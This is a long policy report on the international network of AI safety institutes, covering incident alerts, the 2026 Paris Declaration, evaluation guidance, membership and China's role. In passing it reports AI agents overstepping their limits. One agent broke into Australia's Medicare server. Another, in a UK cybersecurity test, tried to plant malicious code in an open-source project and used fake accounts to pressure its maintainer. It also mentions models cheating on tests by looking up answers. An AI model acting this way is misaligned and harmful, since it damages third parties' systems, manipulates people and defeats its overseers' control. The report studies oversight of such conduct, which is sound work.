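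Under a procedure OpenAI announced on 16 September, it will publish incidents within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. However, Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally go on a slower track. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these cases. The deadlines are also for telling the public, but the owner of a vulnerable server needs to be told first, in private.

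Institutes can themselves be the source of a warning. In August 2026 the British institute reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond its bounds during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The institute published its findings, which is a good way to warn nine partners about a pattern of behaviour but would be a bad way to warn them about a flaw that attackers could still use.

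### What governments and companies agreed in Paris

Six weeks after Australia announced the breach, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for a meeting on AI safety. It produced a declaration on 9 November 2026, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands published, with a list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" for preventing harm from cascading, but their commitments on these systems are much less definite.

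| Strength of the wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Commit or agree | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, in general terms; publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format; confidential channels for whistleblowers; ways for developers to shut down their own models |
| Recognise the value of | Aligning how they classify incidents; sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm |
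| Recognise the value of exploring | Whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be |

The alert provisions include no severity scale, deadline or list of contacts. A government could therefore spend a year considering whether a mechanism would help and still comply with the text. The declaration gives the Network a role in evaluation, where it could help make methods and results more comparable. The alert provisions do not mention the Network and refer instead to existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

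The Dutch government lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of them belong to the Network. Its other members, Australia, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United States and the EU, did not sign, although three EU member states did. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc lists only six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The government's list seems more reliable.

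If another agent got into Australia's Medicare system, the declaration would cover OpenAI but not the Australian government, which the agent had harmed, or the government of the United States, where OpenAI is based. Australia's absence is a little surprising, since in September it joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. The complaint is fair, but other problems may matter more for alerts. Penalties could make a reluctant company report, and OpenAI's 29-day wait is a good argument for them. A legal duty would add less between institutes, because a member that wants to warn another mainly needs to know whom to call and what it may disclose. Computer security incident responders have exchanged warnings for decades with almost no legal obligation to do so.

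### How computer security teams learned to warn each other

In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Experts at different universities worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble reaching each other, partly because some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and other organisations later set up their own. When another worm struck in October 1989, the teams struggled to coordinate across different time zones, languages and procedures, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. It now has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities.

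FIRST mainly makes it easier for teams to find and trust each other, and it gives no orders during an incident. Two existing members must sponsor any team that wants to join. They vouch for the team and check how it works, including how it protects sensitive information. Members then meet at conferences and training courses, so an analyst in Seoul may already know the person in Ottawa whose help she needs.

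FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a message may be shared. Red messages are for the individual recipients only. Recipients may share amber messages with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, green messages with the wider security community, and clear messages with anyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them can expect others to share less with it. The Network could adopt the labels without a new agreement among governments. A British message about an unrepaired flaw in Australia's portal would be labelled red and sent only to Australia. After the repair, the other members could receive a green version explaining how the agent had got in.

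It is hard to establish how well all this works. The growth of FIRST suggests that teams find it worth the fee, but nobody can observe how the same incidents would have gone without it. There is better evidence on whom to warn. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) warned thousands of organisations about security flaws and varied who received the message. Writing directly to the affected network's listed contact, with full details, worked better than going through national response teams, though most of those contacted still did nothing. Because intermediaries can slow a warning down, an institute that learns of a breach should write to the victim and the victim's national institute at the same time.

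Politics can also affect a technical forum. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Malicious software spreads regardless of membership, so each suspension left a gap in coverage. The Network has only ten members, and losing one that connects many of the others would do more damage.

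### Ties, powers and clearances

The institutes' working ties are mostly between individual researchers, but an alert system needs ties between posts, with a phone number that somebody answers whoever holds the job. Researchers who spent months comparing test scores know each other and would probably call in an emergency. The warning would then depend on chance personal connections, as happened after the Haiti earthquake, and researchers go on holiday and change jobs. Warnings from companies would often reach the American institute first, so members need a second route, probably through London, in case the American institute is slow to pass them on.

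Legal powers are scarcer among the network's members. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and no other member has a comparable right to receive reports from companies. It is unclear whether that duty would cover an unreleased model that broke into a server in Australia. The institutes also cannot order a hospital or a benefits agency to repair its systems, so they would have to pass a warning to an authority that can.

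This raises the objection that the institutes are the wrong bodies to warn each other. Most governments already have a computer emergency response team, and Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the recent incidents. On that view, the Medicare breach was an ordinary intrusion, even though the intruder was unusual, and it was right for the Australian AI Safety Institute to come late on the list. This is a good argument about who should be in charge.

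The case for leaving the institutes out is weaker. A response team can fix the vulnerability in one server, but it may not know that the same model has been trying to get into other systems, or why a model that was asked for statistics broke into a server. The institutes study this kind of behaviour. Mengesha and colleagues also found that existing institutions are least prepared for a loss of control, where there may be no server to repair. It makes sense for the response team to handle the incident while the institute immediately receives a copy of the report and tells its counterparts what the model did.

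Security clearances limit what the institutes can pass on. Each government clears its own staff, and a British clearance gives no right to American secrets unless the two governments have agreed. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have long shared intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but they make up only 6 of the 45 possible pairs of Network members. Other members have narrower arrangements, and the Network has no common standard for handling secret material. A warning based on intelligence would therefore reach some members late, or in a version too vague to act on. Officials can reduce the problem by writing the useful part of the warning ("check this software for this flaw") so that no clearance is needed to read it.

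The Network is not currently a resilience network, but it could become a modest one without new laws if its members agreed on a definition of an incident, three or four severity levels, a set of sharing labels and a shared duty rota. It could not make companies report incidents, and most of the delay in the Medicare case came before any institute could have known about it. The members could measure their progress by sending an unannounced test message late on a Saturday and timing the nine replies.

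## How can testing methods spread to more countries?

Testing methods have to reach countries with no institute and private firms that test models commercially, whereas an alert system for ten members needs little more than ten contacts. The members cannot work alongside every such country and firm as they did in the joint exercises, so spreading the methods requires a scale network, mostly of the kind Slaughter calls replication, which starts with a template.

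### What the Network published in 2026

Members of the Network met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published their template, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the eight points are uncontroversial: an evaluation should have a stated purpose, other people should be able to repeat it, and the report should give the uncertainty and a summary that a policymaker can follow. Two points require more work from evaluators, who should check the quality of their results even when they are short of resources, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

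Several harder questions remained open: whether every test should rest on a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what an evaluator with little money should do first and what it should keep secret, how flexible a template for reports should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Some members then took one question each. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about disclosure and France's about priorities.

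The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, at the time of a meeting in Seoul. The UK, as Network Coordinator, had agreed to lead the drafting. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, which test models for governments or businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) scores the answers, and only tests that already exist, which the members expect newcomers to start with.

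The guidance does not cover how to build a new test, attack a model's safeguards, test agents or interpret results. It also has no advice on testing in several languages, although this was one of the eight points in February and the members had learned a lot about it from their own multilingual exercise. This seems the most serious gap in a document meant for use in many countries.

### What the guidance asks of an evaluator

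Suppose a health ministry hires a small firm to test a chatbot. Under the guidance, the firm should begin with its *objective*, which covers why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure. For example, a test can measure whether the chatbot "answers nurses' questions about drug doses correctly", whereas "medical knowledge" is too vague. The firm should then read some of the questions in any public test it is considering, because multiple-choice exam questions may measure something else. It should also avoid a test on which all the leading models score close to 100%, since such a test can no longer distinguish between them.

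For *comparability*, the firm should score every model's answers with the same criteria and the same judge. Whether it should also give every model the same instructions depends on what it wants to learn. It should hold the prompt constant to learn how models respond to that prompt, but it may need different instructions for each model to learn what each can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. The institutes disagreed about this in their pilot reading test, and the guidance settles the disagreement by requiring the evaluator to state which question it is answering.

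*Capability elicitation* means getting a model to show its full abilities. The firm can reword its instructions, let the model reason for longer or change other settings. It should record what it changed, why, and what happened. It should not make these adjustments using the questions reserved for the final score. The Network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for a final run.

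*Record keeping* means saving everything the model received and produced, along with the reasoning of any AI judge. The firm should also record the model's version, the firm's own code and settings, and the company whose servers ran the model, because a model's abilities can vary with how a provider runs it. Complete records make it possible to catch cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online.

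### One model, two scores

The rule about separate questions is easy to break because breaking it can feel thorough. Suppose two evaluators give the same model the same 100 questions, the model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly, and the wording of the instructions has no effect. Each evaluator's score will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 points.

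Evaluator A tries three wordings on all 100 questions and reports the best score. Evaluator B has more staff, so it tries twenty wordings and reports the best of those. On average, A reports a score of about 74 and B about 78. Both believe they have found a wording that brings out the model's abilities, but their higher scores are due to chance, and B's extra attempts make its result less accurate. If each had chosen a wording using one set of questions and then tested it once on fresh ones, both would have scored 70 on average, however many wordings they had tried.

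However, the rule makes scores less precise. If the evaluators keep only 25 of the 100 questions for the final run, the 95% margin of error doubles from about 9 points to 18. Their scores would no longer be too high, but they would typically differ from each other by about 10 points, more than before. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 fresh questions. Repeating the run has limited benefit because real models tend to get the same questions wrong each time. A newcomer with a small test could easily miss the Network's footnote saying that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

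*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the contribution to the series from Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED), gives a similar example. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. The interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. CAISI compared statistical methods on data from 22 models and found that a more elaborate one often measured the uncertainty more precisely. The Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty but does not specify a method, so two firms with identical data could publish different margins of error.

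### From guidance to standard

The guidance is voluntary. It would gain force if a standards body turned it into a formal standard, or if a law or contract referred to it.

Much of the Network's guidance comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency that CAISI is part of. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and has three parts: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts closely and mostly leaves the third to others. Outsiders asked for changes during the comment period, including researchers at Princeton University, who urged NIST to make a model's reliability a goal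 of testing in its own right, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough.

The main international route is the joint committee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that national delegations have equal votes and that the committee acts on members' proposals instead of setting its own agenda. The process is slow, and revisions typically come every five years. ISO and IEC sell most of the finished standards because they rely on the income. The Network's guidance is free, which is an advantage for evaluators in poor countries.

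The same paper compares three groups that could write safety standards with the institutes' help.

| Group | Able to respond quickly | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
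| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, but the trade-off is plausible, and it suggests that the institutes should write first and let the wider committee adopt what has worked. NIST is trying something similar in the United States with its "Zero Drafts". It collects comments, writes a thorough draft and then plans to hand it to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). That draft covers documentation, but NIST has also outlined one on AI testing, which it wants to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. There is no public sign that the Network has offered its own guidance to a standards body.

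The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. For the most capable general-purpose models, companies can already use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. According to the Network's guidance, this code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test. A company could use the guidance to meet those requirements, but following it would not prove compliance.

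Testing methods would probably spread fastest through the EU, because every company that sells a model in Europe will soon take an interest in any method the EU AI Office uses to judge one. But this would also change what the Network's members have agreed to, since their guidance is currently optional advice for evaluators. A method that decides whether a product stays on the market needs more scrutiny than optional advice, and the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what such a decision would need most.

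### Has anyone outside the Network adopted it?

There is no public evidence that an evaluator outside the Network has adopted the guidance, though members have publicised it as their own work. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a plain summary with a link to the British site, a day after the launch.

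Adoption of the guidance would be hard to recognise. The guidance is only four months old, and an evaluator can follow it without telling anyone. The Network also drew on protocols from METR and RAND, two American research organisations, so a firm that already worked this way would appear to comply without having changed anything. A test report that cites the guidance, or a government contract that requires it, would be better evidence.

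This lack of evidence is not unusual. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few of the many resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. Julia Lane similarly complains in a NIST report that organisations often develop AI standards with no formal way to measure adoption, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. Lane expects people to adopt standards that meet a practical need.

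Independent evaluators may need protection from company control more urgently than advice on settings. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They asked that evaluators have editorial control, that payment not depend on the findings, and that reports be open about how much access the evaluator had. Even a perfect three-way split of its questions does little for a testing firm if a company can stop it from publishing its findings. The Network could make its guidance more useful to evaluators by adding similar conditions, and its government members have more influence over companies than a small testing firm does.

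### How securities regulators did it

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, is an example of how a common way of working can spread from a small group to most of the world. In May 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 had made it urgent to trace money across borders, its members agreed a multilateral memorandum of understanding on exchanging information, which is not legally binding. An American regulator who suspects that somebody traded on inside information through a bank in another country can use it to ask the regulator there for the records. Before 2002, regulators mostly relied on separate agreements between two countries, and 100 regulators would need 4,950 such agreements to cover every pair.

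To join, an applicant has to show, law by law, that it can obtain bank and brokerage records, identify the people who really own an account, and pass this information to a foreign regulator. It must be able to help even if the conduct under investigation would have been legal in its own country. A team of existing signatories checks the answers, and many applicants have failed at first because of bank secrecy laws or because they lacked the power to share what they collected. IOSCO let these regulators appear on a separate public list if they committed to seeking the missing powers. Its experts helped them find the gaps in their laws and draft amendments.

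IOSCO also put pressure on its members. In 2005 it asked all of them to sign, or to commit to signing, by 2010. It later set 2013 as the deadline for signing in full, and then began to restrict the influence of those that had not. About two dozen regulators had signed in the early years, and about 130 have now. Requests for help rose from 56 in 2003 to 526 in 2006 and more than 3,000 in 2015.

Some of the growth in requests would have happened anyway, because cross-border trading also grew, and not every request leads to a conviction. The number of requests is still much better evidence that the system works than the number of signatures, since regulators have no reason to send thousands of requests through a system that does not work. The Network has no comparable figure. It could count how many published test reports cite its guidance, or how many outside organisations run its tests.

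The comparison with IOSCO's arrangement has a limit. Only regulators that join the arrangement get help from the other signatories, which gives them a reason to ask their parliaments for new powers. Anyone can download the Network's guidance for free, so nobody is rewarded for showing that they follow it. A strict entry test would also make no sense for advice to small firms.

The Network could, however, offer evaluators something scarce, the chance to have a model tested on private questions. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. Canada's institute therefore recommends keeping a large share of the questions private and suggests that the Network's members are well suited to looking after them. This means that some tests cannot be shared as freely as testing methods. An evaluator that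 had shown it kept good records and protected confidential material could send its model to a member to be tested on the private questions, which would reward good practice much as IOSCO does.

### Whose methods spread?

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) that networks of national regulators tend to spread the rules of powerful countries to weaker ones. American securities regulators, for instance, trained foreign officials and encouraged other countries to copy American law. This is partly due to power, since a country that wants access to American investors has a reason to please American regulators. The rest is because the more agencies use one set of rules, the more a newcomer gains by adopting it.

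The Network's guidance fits this description fairly well. It refers to the American draft about ten times, and the only government publications in its bibliography come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Commission. NIST was open about American aims in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It noted that the February consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. It wanted the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it promised to keep advocating American interests.

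American influence still has limits. The guidance uses the British institute's term "capability elicitation" where the American draft has "performance optimisation", and the tools it recommends are British and Singaporean. Other countries may also find American vocabulary harder to adopt in future. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though it left existing legal definitions alone for now. CAISSI's latest draft, which NIST opened for comment on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), already uses the new term. The draft concerns how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, a subject the Network has left for later. If the members take it up, they will probably start from an American text again.

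It's hard to see how Kenya would lose by adopting an American agency's practices for saving logs or keeping tuning questions separate. But another country's choices about what to test and which answers are acceptable may not suit Kenya. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* warns that AI governance could become "an exported product", with methods from a few countries that miss how a system performs elsewhere. For example, an evaluator in Nairobi could follow all of the agency's guidance, run a respected English test, and learn nothing about mobile payment fraud.

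The usual reply to Raustiala is that shared methods help weaker agencies most. He made part of this argument himself, since he thought networks could strengthen agencies that lacked skills and staff. A large institute has the resources to invent its own procedures, but a small one benefits greatly from a free tool and a tested procedure, which let it check a company's claims about its model instead of having to accept them. Similarly, under IOSCO's arrangement, a small regulator can ask the American regulator for records it could not obtain alone.

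The reply is right about skills, but countries can also import rules without enforcing them. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) found in *The World Price of Insider Trading* that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading by the end of the 1990s, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. A ministry could similarly announce that it follows international best practice on AI testing without running any tests.

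The Atlantic Council suggests regional networks that develop their own expertise and also contribute to a shared baseline. This would be especially useful for testing in different languages. Kiswahili speakers live in several East African countries, so one regional group could write and score tests for all of them. The group would decide what is worth measuring and follow the Network's rules for measuring it.

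### What the Network has and what it lacks

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A template | Guidance on automated tests; members plan to turn to agents next | Advice on testing in several languages |
| Shared tools | Inspect (British) and Moonshot (Singaporean), both free | Help for newcomers who get stuck; computing power |
| Translation | Prompts from the multilingual exercise | People to score answers, year after year |
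| Training | Meetings, articles by members | A regular course, or placements at an institute |
| Quality control | Advice to compare results with published scores | Reference results that a newcomer can check itself against |
| Money | Each member's own budget | A common fund |

Shared tools are the Network's greatest strength in spreading testing methods. CAISI, the American centre, runs its evaluations on Inspect, a British tool, though no agreement required it to. It has also used Inspect to search transcripts for models that had cheated. Software spreads because it saves its users work, and it can spread good practice too, for example by saving complete logs by default. An evaluator who installs the right program may follow much of the written guidance without reading it. The shared repository planned in the Paris Declaration could help similarly.

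Reference results would take little work to add. Two or three institutes could run a public test on an open model, agree on the score and publish the settings and logs. A newcomer who ran the same test and got a very different score would know that something was wrong with its set-up. The guidance already advises evaluators to look into large differences from developers' published scores, but developers do not always publish enough detail for this.

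Translating a test is fairly cheap. A set of 320 questions of 50 words each comes to 16,000 words, which would take one translator about eight days at 2,000 words a day, plus time for a second speaker to check the translation. Scoring is a continuing expense because people have to check the AI judge's verdicts for every new model. AI judges have done worst in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili, so countries where these languages are spoken face higher costs than English-speaking countries and usually have less money to cover them.

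Training is the weakest point in spreading testing methods. The members have met alongside research conferences in San Diego and Seoul, which is convenient for people already attending. The guidance explicitly leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should follow first. In its article, France's institute sensibly suggests first identifying the decision the test will inform, then running a light test, and going further only if the result calls for it. But new evaluators learn more by running tests with someone experienced, so six months in London or Singapore would probably help a Kenyan or Indonesian engineer more than another document.

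IOSCO's members pay fees, which support a permanent office in Madrid. The Network has no common fund. The closest it has come is the American aid for partner countries announced in San Francisco. That aid was to come through the US aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, and it is unclear how much of it was spent. A common fund could be small, since employing four people to answer questions, run courses and maintain reference results might cost £400,000 a year, or about 0.6% of the British institute's budget.

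## Who should belong to the Network, and on what terms?

A common fund would force the members to decide who pays into it, and therefore who belongs to the Network. They have never published a membership rule. In 2024 the American hosts called the ten members "initial", which suggests they expected more to join. But the AI Security Institute listed the same ten in July 2026, and there was no public sign of a change by early December.

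### What another member costs

If every member had a tie to every other, an eleventh member would need ten new ties. Assuming each tie takes two days of staff time a month from each of the two members, that would add 40 staff days a month (10 × 2 × 2). If newcomers have ties only to two members of a small core, each newcomer adds 8 staff days a month, however large the group is. Core members supply half of that time, so their staff time still limits how far the group can grow.

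Agreement also gets harder as the Network grows. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper that Microsoft funded, the Network works by consensus or lets members opt in because they haven't agreed on any other arrangement. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. Ten members would all accept it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and twenty only about 36%. Real members talk to each other and revise their drafts, so these figures are too low, but a bigger group will still tend to produce vaguer texts.

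These drawbacks matter most for a task network, which gains little from an institute that brings no new language, skill or type of risk. They matter less for a resilience network, where a member that only exchanges general alerts needs little more than a contact who responds to them. A scale network often gains the most from admitting countries with the least to contribute, and a skill test would exclude them.

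### What outsiders proposed in 2024

Four sets of proposals appeared in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. The most detailed came from IAPS, an American think tank, which suggested three tiers.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | A vote, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Work in all activities, and help with running the Network |
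| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | A place in working groups, some shared resources, no vote | Work in those groups, and relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | A place in particular projects | Expert advice |

IAPS favoured tiered membership because bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already use tiers to include more participants and still get things done. Core members would see everything, so they would need strong cybersecurity. IAPS acknowledged that some countries might resent the tier they were given.

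The tiered scheme has drawbacks for the Network. The Network holds no votes, so a core member's main privilege would be access to shared material. The scheme would also have placed the founders in different tiers. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create an institute, so both might have started as associates. Australia would since have become a core member. Kenya might still be an associate, with a lower status than it has now and less reason to stay.

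CSIS wanted the Network to admit more countries, but only those that could show a minimum of expertise and capacity. Other countries could take part through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD and the G20. CSIS feared that a large group would act more slowly and find it harder to reach consensus, and that even friendly countries might lack the skills to contribute. It also proposed that members who put in more time, money and expertise should have more say.

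That last idea would reward effort, but contributions are hard to weigh. CSIS expected it to favour the American and British institutes. If influence depended on budget alone, the American centre would now have about an eighth of Britain's, although most of the leading developers are American. Kenya would have almost none, even though it wrote fraud tasks for the agent exercise.

The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) asked for clear membership criteria and put more weight on reaching more countries. It suggested that groups of countries could share a regional institute, modelled on the EU's seat, and that the Network should work with the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and an AI centre that China runs with the BRICS countries. It argued that many countries have an interest in safe AI but neither the means nor the wish to set up an institute.

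In *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, written for the Atlantic Council, LaRivee (2024) accepted that a small group decides faster but thought it limited the Network's impact. He recommended that the Network first keep to technical work and help researchers in Africa and Latin America, and admit more members later.

The members have adopted few of these proposals. They have no tiers, no published entry test and no weighted say, and the EU is still the only regional member. They have kept to technical work, as LaRivee advised, and the name they adopted in December 2025 made that focus explicit. Companies and civil society groups also joined the members at their Seoul meeting in July 2026, which is close to observer status, though they were not called observers. The members may have done both for reasons unrelated to the proposals.

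### Which Chinese bodies could take part?

China has several bodies that do parts of an AI safety institute's work. In 2024, when China had no official national institute, IAPS identified the first three bodies in the table. The fourth, formed in February 2025, brings together several existing organisations, including the other three.

| Body | What it is | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research laboratory | The evaluation platform OpenCompass; a safety benchmark that includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
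| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Evaluations on its own platform, Fangsheng |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Research on governance; meetings with foreign experts |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of research bodies | Represents Chinese AI safety work abroad |

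Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best match for joint testing because it builds and runs tests. The association looks more like a national counterpart, but it seems to exist mainly for international discussion. The academy could speak most directly for the government, which would help with warnings but make some members more nervous about sharing methods.

### The case for and against including China

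The best argument for including China is that its developers make advanced models that people worldwide can download. The institutes can test those models without anyone's permission, but they cannot see unreleased ones. A Chinese developer also has little reason to act on findings from a group that excludes its country. China has expertise in testing, too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

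There is also a self-interested argument for including China. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A shared testing group would presumably do the same. But it would also give China insight into the other members, so this argument is unlikely to reassure anyone who already worries about leaks.

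Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January for official talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Neither speaks for the government, but such views feed into the debate in Beijing.

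The main argument against admitting China is that the Network's work depends on frank exchange, and some evaluation methods are too sensitive for even the present members to share freely. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles between the two countries. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote before the September summit that earlier efforts had turned into airings of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues. The Network would be poorly equipped to manage such disputes because it consists of ten technical offices and has no secretariat.

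American policy is a further obstacle to full Chinese membership. NIST has said that it wants the Network to counter authoritarian influence, a goal the Network could hardly pursue with China as a member. If the United States left in protest, the Network would lose the member closest to most of the leading companies. Admitting China as a full member would therefore probably do more harm than good at present.

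### Partial options

China could become an *associate member*. IAPS points to the Bletchley summit, where the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Associate membership would give China a recognised place, but every agenda item could start an argument about whether China should be present.

The Network could also admit *Chinese institutions or scientists as observers* without admitting their government. LaRivee thought the Network's narrow technical mandate might let Chinese experts take part even if some members found cooperation on policy unacceptable. Separating participants from their government is fairly unconvincing for a think tank inside a ministry. It is more convincing for university researchers, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who have already written about extreme risks with Western colleagues.

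IAPS's most practical idea is a project with an end date. If cooperation on one test goes badly, the damage ends with the project, and the members learn something about whether to try again.

Such a project would not need confidential information, since the pilot's maths test used a public benchmark and a public model. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Network members could run a similar test, each on its own computers, and publish their scores and settings. Singapore might be the best host because it brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

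### What has the new US–China dialogue changed?

The US and Chinese governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks achieved little, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to the two sides expecting to have different conversations. No second round followed. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to restart the talks.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to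 speed up work on military crisis communications.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

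Finance and trade officials lead the dialogue, and neither government has so far announced a role for the American centre or for any of the Chinese bodies above. Other Network members might not receive warnings shared through the dialogue. If a Chinese model broke into a hospital system in Canada, for example, China might warn the United States, and Canada would hear of the warning only if the Americans passed it on.

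Tying the dialogue to trade is also risky, because a quarrel over tariffs could stop the dialogue, and negotiators may be tempted to exchange concessions in one area for concessions in the other. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments.

Still, the dialogue may do more for Chinese participation than the Network could have alone. If the governments discuss how to assess models before deployment, they will need a method, and the institutes have the expertise to supply one. American officials have also suggested that the two countries' AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. This would be more useful if someone independent checked what the laboratories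 reported. A small comparison between the American centre and Shanghai AI Laboratory would give the dialogue a concrete task, and the other members could see how it went before deciding on anything larger.

### India and other countries outside the Network

India is the strongest candidate for ordinary membership. In January 2025 it announced an AI safety institute, designed as a small hub that works through universities and other research bodies, and in February 2026 it hosted the global AI summit. The Network timed its first points of agreement for that summit, according to UK AISI, but it is unclear whether India has asked to join or been invited.

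India could supply human scorers for Telugu and Hindi, where the AI judges in the joint tests were especially unreliable, and for many other languages. An Indian institute would also know which prompts sound natural in India and which are only translations.

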